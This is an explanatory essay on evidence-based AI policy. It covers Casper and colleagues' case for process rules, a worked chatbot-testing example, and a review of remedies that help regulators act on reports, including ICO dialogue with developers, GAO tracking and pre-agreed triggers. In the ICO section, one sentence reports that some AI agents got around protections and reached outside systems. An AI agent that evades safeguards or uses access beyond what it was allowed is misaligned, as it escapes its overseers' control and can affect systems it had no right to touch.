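In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that governments should require stronger evidence of risk for policies that commit them more firmly to a course of action.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that requiring strong evidence before regulating can delay the rules that would produce that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed shortly after launch in 1986. Nine successes in nine flights are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%.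 Tobacco companies long used calls for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

Their proposal depends on the difference between *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and *process* rules, which govern how they work and what they must document. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules now. They list 15 aims for process rules, including registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of these as of February 2025, and the UK only one, a government testing institute.

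The chatbot example shows when this argument works. Without a test, the first regulator would leave all 1,000 chatbots in use, because a 10% chance of danger is below its threshold of 20%, and the 100 dangerous ones would do €10 billion of harm. With the test, it would withdraw 170 chatbots at a cost of €3.4 billion, and the 20 dangerous ones it missed would do €2 billion of harm. Requiring the test would therefore save €4.6 million per chatbot, so it would be worthwhile if the test cost less than that. The second regulator would gain nothing from the test, because a single flag never raises the chance of danger above 60%. A process rule is valuable only if some possible result would change a decision and the results are reported honestly. For years, Gujarat's factories had to file pollution audits, and many of the readings were false.

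Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that process rules are burdensome by arguing that the largest developers have already promised many of the same steps. They also argue that disclosure would lead to stricter rules, as some fear, only if the information persuaded policymakers.

Bommasani's side has since moved towards part of this position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested after the veto, counts modelling and simulation as evidence alongside observed harm. Bommasani and others also argued in 2025 that policy should generate evidence faster through testing before release, more disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers. They favour agreeing in advance which evidence would trigger which response, so that people who disagree about the risk can still agree on a plan. Transformer, a newsletter on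 AI policy, had warned in 2024 that tests were still too immature for governments to write such triggers into law. The two camps now disagree less about whether to gather evidence than about how much a binding restriction needs.

Acting on thin evidence also has drawbacks. In the chatbot example, a regulator that withdrew every flagged product would remove 90 safe ones to stop 80 dangerous ones. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticises the June order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government relied on verbal evidence without an expert evaluation report, and companies could not know in advance what would make a model too dangerous. This uncertainty can disrupt businesses around the world that rely on these models.

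In August, the White House decided to keep its updated framework for testing AI models secret. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) accepts secrecy for details that would help attackers, but not for the criteria or the definition of which models the framework covers. This seems right even if one favours tougher rules. Officials may have had good reason to fear a large harm in June, but outsiders cannot tell a justified emergency order from an arbitrary one without a stated probability, harm or cost.

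Two replies from 2026 address how regulators should proceed while the evidence is incomplete. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the EU's AI Office, think the case for producing more evidence leaves out how much testing a regulator may legally demand. EU law requires measures to be proportionate. A required test must provide useful information about the risk, be no more burdensome than any equally effective test, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. Nobody yet has a settled way to measure how much information a test provides. The €4.6 million in the chatbot example is one possible measure, but calculating it requires knowing how often the test is wrong.

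In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that governments can revise rules as they learn, so they need not choose between acting now and waiting. They recall that early railway authorities worried about passengers suffocating at 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers. But they concede that rules are hard to agree on and tend to persist even when new evidence suggests a change.

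The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026) proposes that American agencies stop refining their forecasts once more precision would add little, state which of their choices rest on values, and schedule reviews to check their predictions against results. The paper cites a study of 13 environmental rules in which, in nearly 70% of cases, companies complied in ways officials had not expected. The reviews would not be binding, so an agency could find that its rule was failing and still leave it in place.

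## What makes it more likely that a report leads to action?

An official may accept that a finding is strong enough to act on and still not act. Researchers and governments have tried to change this by shortening reports, introducing officials to experts, hiring technical staff and requiring agencies to reply in public. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from fields other than AI.

### Shorter documents

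Summarizing a report may do little to make officials act on it. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries* (Petkovic et al., 2016) found only six studies of whether summaries of systematic reviews lead health officials and managers to use more research. Systematic reviews collect and weigh all the studies on a question. Two of the six studies measured decisions, and both found little or no difference between people who had the summary and people who did not. The summaries also made little difference to what readers knew or believed, although readers found them slightly easier to understand than the full reviews.

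Two studies are too few to rule out a modest effect on decisions. But the result is plausible, because a summary helps only officials who would have acted if they had understood the report, not those who lack the power to act or would lose something by acting. In the supermarket experiment, readers of one-page cards wrote better emails, but that is compatible with this explanation because the participants had no real decision to make.

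Whoever writes the summary also controls what busy readers learn. When the Home Office summarized the police facial recognition test, for example, it left out the error rates by group.

*The Science of Using Science* (2016), by Laurenz Langer, Janice Tripney and David Gough, draws on 36 reviews of attempts to increase the use of research. Sending material to decision makers did not work on its own. Easier access helped when the same programme also gave people an opportunity and a reason to use the material. Training helped when it raised people's motivation as well as their skills. For AI, this suggests that a regulator's staff will make more use of a bias audit summary if it comes with a date on which they must decide whether to open a case.

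### Introductions to researchers

Officials often say personal contact helps, but they may overrate it. Max Crowley and colleagues (2021) tested its effect on the US Congress in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*. They randomly chose which congressional offices and which researchers on child and family policy took part in a programme that connected the two. Go-betweens found out what each office was working on and introduced it to suitable researchers. Afterwards, the offices in the programme valued research more as a way to understand issues than the other offices did, and the bills they introduced made more use of research.

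The second result is more convincing because it comes from the text of bills rather than from what staff told an interviewer. But most bills in Congress never become law, and a sponsor can cite research to support a decision already made. The trial therefore shows that contact gets research further into the legislative process, but not that it changes what government does.

The form of contact seems to matter. Langer and colleagues found that unstructured collaboration was less likely to succeed than light but clearly defined arrangements, at least at making people more able or willing to use evidence. A monthly call between a regulator and a testing institute may achieve less than a single meeting held a week before a decision.

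AI also has a problem with conflicts of interest that child policy mostly doesn't. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work, or recently worked, for the companies that build them, so a go-between who introduces officials to the most knowledgeable person available may be introducing them to an interested party. The go-between's funding matters too, because whoever picks the experts influences what officials hear.

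### Expertise inside the regulator

A regulator with its own specialists can check a company's tests, notice what is missing and run its own tests. Britain's cybersecurity agency probably described the limits of the GPT-6.2 Astra test so accurately because it had helped review the test's design.

No government can test everything itself, so Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, asked which audits it should keep. They compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, including those for aircraft, company accounts, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work when four conditions held:

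- A failure could badly hurt people outside the industry.
- The risks were hard to predict.
- Checking a company's claims was expensive.
- The auditor had to see sensitive information.

In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the government judges only the auditors.

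Stein and colleagues apply the same reasoning to advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings or to more of the system than customers can see. Private firms under public oversight could check a developer's management and security, and run tests that only involve sending a model questions and reading its answers. Public bodies would need extensive access to models and facilities, and perhaps hundreds of audit staff in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU. A mix of public money and industry fees could pay for this.

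The study describes how governments divide the work but does not measure whether the audits succeeded. It assumes that an arrangement works well when it suits the conditions in the industry, so if one of the nine regimes developed badly, following the method would mean copying its mistakes. The staffing figure is a rough first estimate, partly because an industry's size is a poor guide to how many audits it needs.

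Technical skill does not give a regulator legal power, as AISI's position shows. Stein and colleagues therefore advise regulators to connect audit results to enforcement. A lack of specialists does not explain every failure. New York's enforcement agency missed most of the problems that the state's auditors later found. The agency's reviews mostly involved checking whether employers had published what the law required.

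Software might reduce some of this work. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK regulators expand generative AI use in oversight* that four British regulators have moved beyond pilots to regular use of generative AI in analysis, supervision and enforcement. It is unknown how much this improves their decisions, and an AI summary of a company's filing will lack whatever the company left out.

### Supervision by dialogue

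A regulator can tell companies what is wrong and press them to fix it without proving a breach. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, did this for two years with developers of *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models that many other products run on. It announced the outcome in October 2026, and DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) lists ten companies that had made changes or committed to them: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

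Most of the changes concern what developers write down and tell people. Developers who train models on personal data without consent usually rely on a "legitimate interest", which they have to justify in a written assessment. According to the law firm TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), the ICO found that these assessments often lacked evidence that the data were necessary and did not examine safeguards in enough detail. Developers agreed to update them and to supply evidence that their methods work. Privacy notices were vague or spread over several documents, so companies published new notices about training or rewrote the old ones.

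The ICO went further on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. It concluded that developers are probably processing such data unless they can show otherwise, and that the law permits this only in limited circumstances. It recommended that developers avoid collecting this data or filter it out. Removing every mention of someone's illness from a training set is much harder than rewriting a privacy notice, which a developer can do in a few weeks. The ICO acknowledges that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with the law, and has raised this with the government.

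The outcome is hard to interpret. The phrase "made, or committed to make" covers both finished work and promises, and the ICO is still monitoring progress on the promises. Some of the companies might have changed their notices anyway. The European Data Protection Board had already confirmed in December 2024 that models can fall under data protection law, so developers selling in the EU had another reason to act. Burt (2026), in *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*, describes the result in the headline as a commitment to abide by data protection laws, which the companies already had to do.

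The score of ten out of ten is also partly due to which companies remained in the programme. It began with 11 developers, but the ICO paused its talks with X.AI after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok system (Burges Salmon, *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else*, 2026). This was a sensible way to handle the case, and the possibility of an investigation may have made the other ten more cooperative. However, the total is weak evidence of how dialogue works with a company in serious dispute with the regulator.

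Dialogue can sometimes lead companies to change their products as well as their paperwork. In January, the ICO (2026) reported that its work with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta led to changes in their generative AI products, including a halt to some data processing until the companies could meet their legal obligations. Stopping a product feature costs a company much more than rewriting a notice, so this is better evidence of influence, although the regulator is again describing its own success.

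Test results now reach the ICO's supervisors as well. DIGIT reports that the ICO has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about recent testing and use of AI agents, after some agents reportedly got around protections and reached outside systems. Asking the testers directly improves on the police case, in which the ICO heard of the bias more than a year late.

### Recommendations that stay on a public list

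The ICO is more likely to keep its promises if someone checks on them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress but can't order them to act, has the most developed system for this. By law, agency heads must tell Congress in writing what they are doing about GAO's recommendations. GAO keeps the recommendations in a public database and generally checks on each one at least once a year. It also writes annually to the heads of most departments about the recommendations it considers most urgent. Officials who don't act on a finding therefore have to explain why repeatedly.

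GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* gives the share of past recommendations that agencies had implemented:

| Fiscal year | Time allowed | Share implemented |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 years | 77% |
| 2021 | 4 years | 76% |
| 2022 | 4 years | 77% |
| 2023 | 4 years | 75% |
| 2024 | 4 years | 70% |
| 2025 | 5 years | 77% |

The last row is higher mostly because it covers a longer period. A four-year window ending in 2024 and a five-year window ending in 2025 both go back to recommendations made in fiscal 2020, so the last two rows appear to follow the same batch. Agencies had carried out 70% of it after four years and 77% after five. GAO had expected 74% by then, so agencies did better than usual in the fifth year, but they still took five years to reach a level that earlier batches had reached in four. GAO attributes the slower pace to increasingly complex problems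 that involve several agencies.

GAO's count also distinguishes between accepting a recommendation and completing it. Agreeing takes little effort, and agencies do it often. In GAO's example, an agency agrees to a recommendation made in 2021 and starts work, but GAO records a benefit only when documents show that the agency changed its practice in 2025. The action must be substantially complete, and GAO must be able to link the benefit to its work. By contrast, the figures for the ICO's police audits show only how many recommendations forces accepted.

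An agency may carry out a recommendation without yet getting the intended result. In 2022, GAO recommended that the US Navy make plans for *predictive maintenance*, which uses sensors to decide when equipment needs repair, and name an office to run it. The Navy has now done both, but that doesn't mean its ships spend less time in the dockyard.

The recommendations that remain open tend to be the difficult ones. GAO named 39 priority recommendations for the Department of Homeland Security in May 2025, and the department had implemented five by July 2026, according to HSToday's *GAO*. NASA Watch quotes a letter in which GAO said NASA had implemented no priority recommendations since the previous August. MeriTalk counts 277 open recommendations to Congress, and according to GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026), lawmakers fully dealt with 11 in the year to May 2026. At that rate, clearing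 the list would take about 25 years even if GAO added nothing to it.

One of the 11 dates from January 2008, when GAO asked Congress to consider tighter financial checks on experimental health programmes run by states. Congress acted in July 2025. Kingdon's theory of policy windows would explain why a list is useful, because the proposal was still on it when a suitable budget bill came along 17 years later. An AI finding rarely stays useful that long. A recommendation to retrain a particular model will be pointless after a few years, but a recommendation to have an independent laboratory check each new match threshold would still make sense.

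There is no comparison group, so nobody knows how many recommendations agencies would carry out if GAO stopped checking. GAO also judges whether agencies have followed the recommendations it writes, and its 80% implementation target gives it some reason to favour achievable requests. It has advantages that few AI testers share, including 3,556 staff, a budget of over $900 million a year, and an audience in Congress, whose requests and mandates account for 96% of its audit effort. In AI regulation, the nearest equivalent is the EU's rule that large platforms must publish a reply to each of their auditor's recommendations.

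### Agreeing on the response in advance

All of these remedies begin after the result is known, when the people it hurts have a reason to dispute it. A regulator can instead announce in advance what it will do in response to each result. Before British police chiefs raised their match threshold, they seem not to have decided how many lost leads they would accept. Stein and colleagues recommend that AI developers commit, before an audit, to specific actions for specific results.

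Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check shows how testing a system before deciding whether to adopt it can lead to action. The city developed this software to pick out welfare applications that deserved further investigation. A 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported that the first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers reduced the gap by adjusting the training data, but when the city tried the software on real applications in 2023, it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It was also not clearly better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and Amsterdam dropped the project.

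As in the police case, a public body tested a biased tool internally, but the incentives were different. Smart Check was not yet in regular service, so caseworkers lost nothing when it was stopped and carried on as before. Organisational inertia had kept the police software running, but here it favoured rejection. Memories of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, must also have made a biased welfare tool politically unattractive. One pilot can't show how much the timing of the test mattered compared with these other reasons, but it suggests that a test is most likely to stop a system if it is done before anyone depends on that system.

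A rule agreed in advance is also more useful if it specifies the size of the test as well as the result that triggers action, because a small test can trigger action by chance. Suppose the city with the invented station cameras had promised to switch them off if the false positive rate for minority passers-by was more than twice the rate for everyone else, and that the software is in fact fair, with a rate of 1% for both groups. A one-day test, with 300 minority passers-by and 1,200 others, would produce about three false matches in the first group and 12 in the second. Luck alone would break the rule in about 9% of such tests. In a week-long test, with 2,000 and 8,000 people, it would almost never do so.

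Such commitments can also be too rigid, since a model might pass every agreed test and still show a danger that nobody had thought of. The regulator would then need the freedom to act, which would give a company that passed the tests some grounds for complaint. A written trigger for action also isn't binding if the body that wrote it can quietly change it.

### A simulated regulator

Regulators cannot easily try out several policies on the same market, so some researchers have begun to simulate markets. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) models six AI developers, a benchmark organisation, funders, a news outlet, 51 groups of customers and a regulator. In some runs, language models make the institutions' strategic decisions. The simulated regulator sees published scores, incidents and news coverage, but not how capable the systems really are or how satisfied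 customers are with them.

The experiment varied the benchmarks but not the regulator's policy. When the benchmark organisation kept its questions and their weighting private, scores reflected customers' satisfaction more accurately on most benchmarks and less accurately on a few. This is relevant to regulators only indirectly, through the quality of the scores they see, and it provides no evidence about whether a report leads to action.

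A simulation like this can show that an outcome follows from a set of assumptions and which of those assumptions it depends on. The researchers set customers' needs by hand and describe their model as a way of generating hypotheses. If a later version found that mandatory replies made developers safer, that would be a reason to try requiring replies in a real market.

### Which remedies have the best evidence?

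The order below reflects how well the evidence could reveal an effect on officials' use of reports, whether or not it found one.

| Remedy | Best evidence | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Arranged contact with researchers | A randomised trial in the US Congress | More research in bills |
| 2. Summaries | Six studies, two of which measured decisions | Easier reading, with little or no effect on decisions |
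| 3. Public tracking and a duty to reply | Years of GAO records, without a comparison group | About three-quarters of recommendations implemented in four or five years |
| 4. Expertise inside the regulator | A comparison of nine auditing regimes | Who does the auditing, but not how well it works |
| 5. Supervision by dialogue | One regulator's account of its own programme | Changes made or promised by ten developers |
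| 6. A response agreed in advance | One city's pilot | A biased tool dropped before wider use |
| 7. AI tools for reading filings | A review of how four regulators use them | Regular use, with no known effect on decisions |

The evidence for all of these is weaker than the evidence from the Gujarat experiment on how to pay auditors, which measured pollution itself. However, that experiment was mainly about making reports truthful.

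The ranking is a poor guide to what a regulator should try first. Summaries rank near the top because researchers have tested them, and mostly found that they don't change decisions. Public tracking has weaker evidence but looks more promising, because it costs little on a small scale and continues after the first meeting or headline. The ICO could easily test it by choosing half of the 107 recommendations from its police audits at random, checking those every three months, and checking the rest after two years. If each recommendation is treated as a separate case, a trial of that size could reliably detect only a large effect, of about 25 percentage points. Regulators would still learn more about the effect of checking from this trial than they can from GAO's figures.
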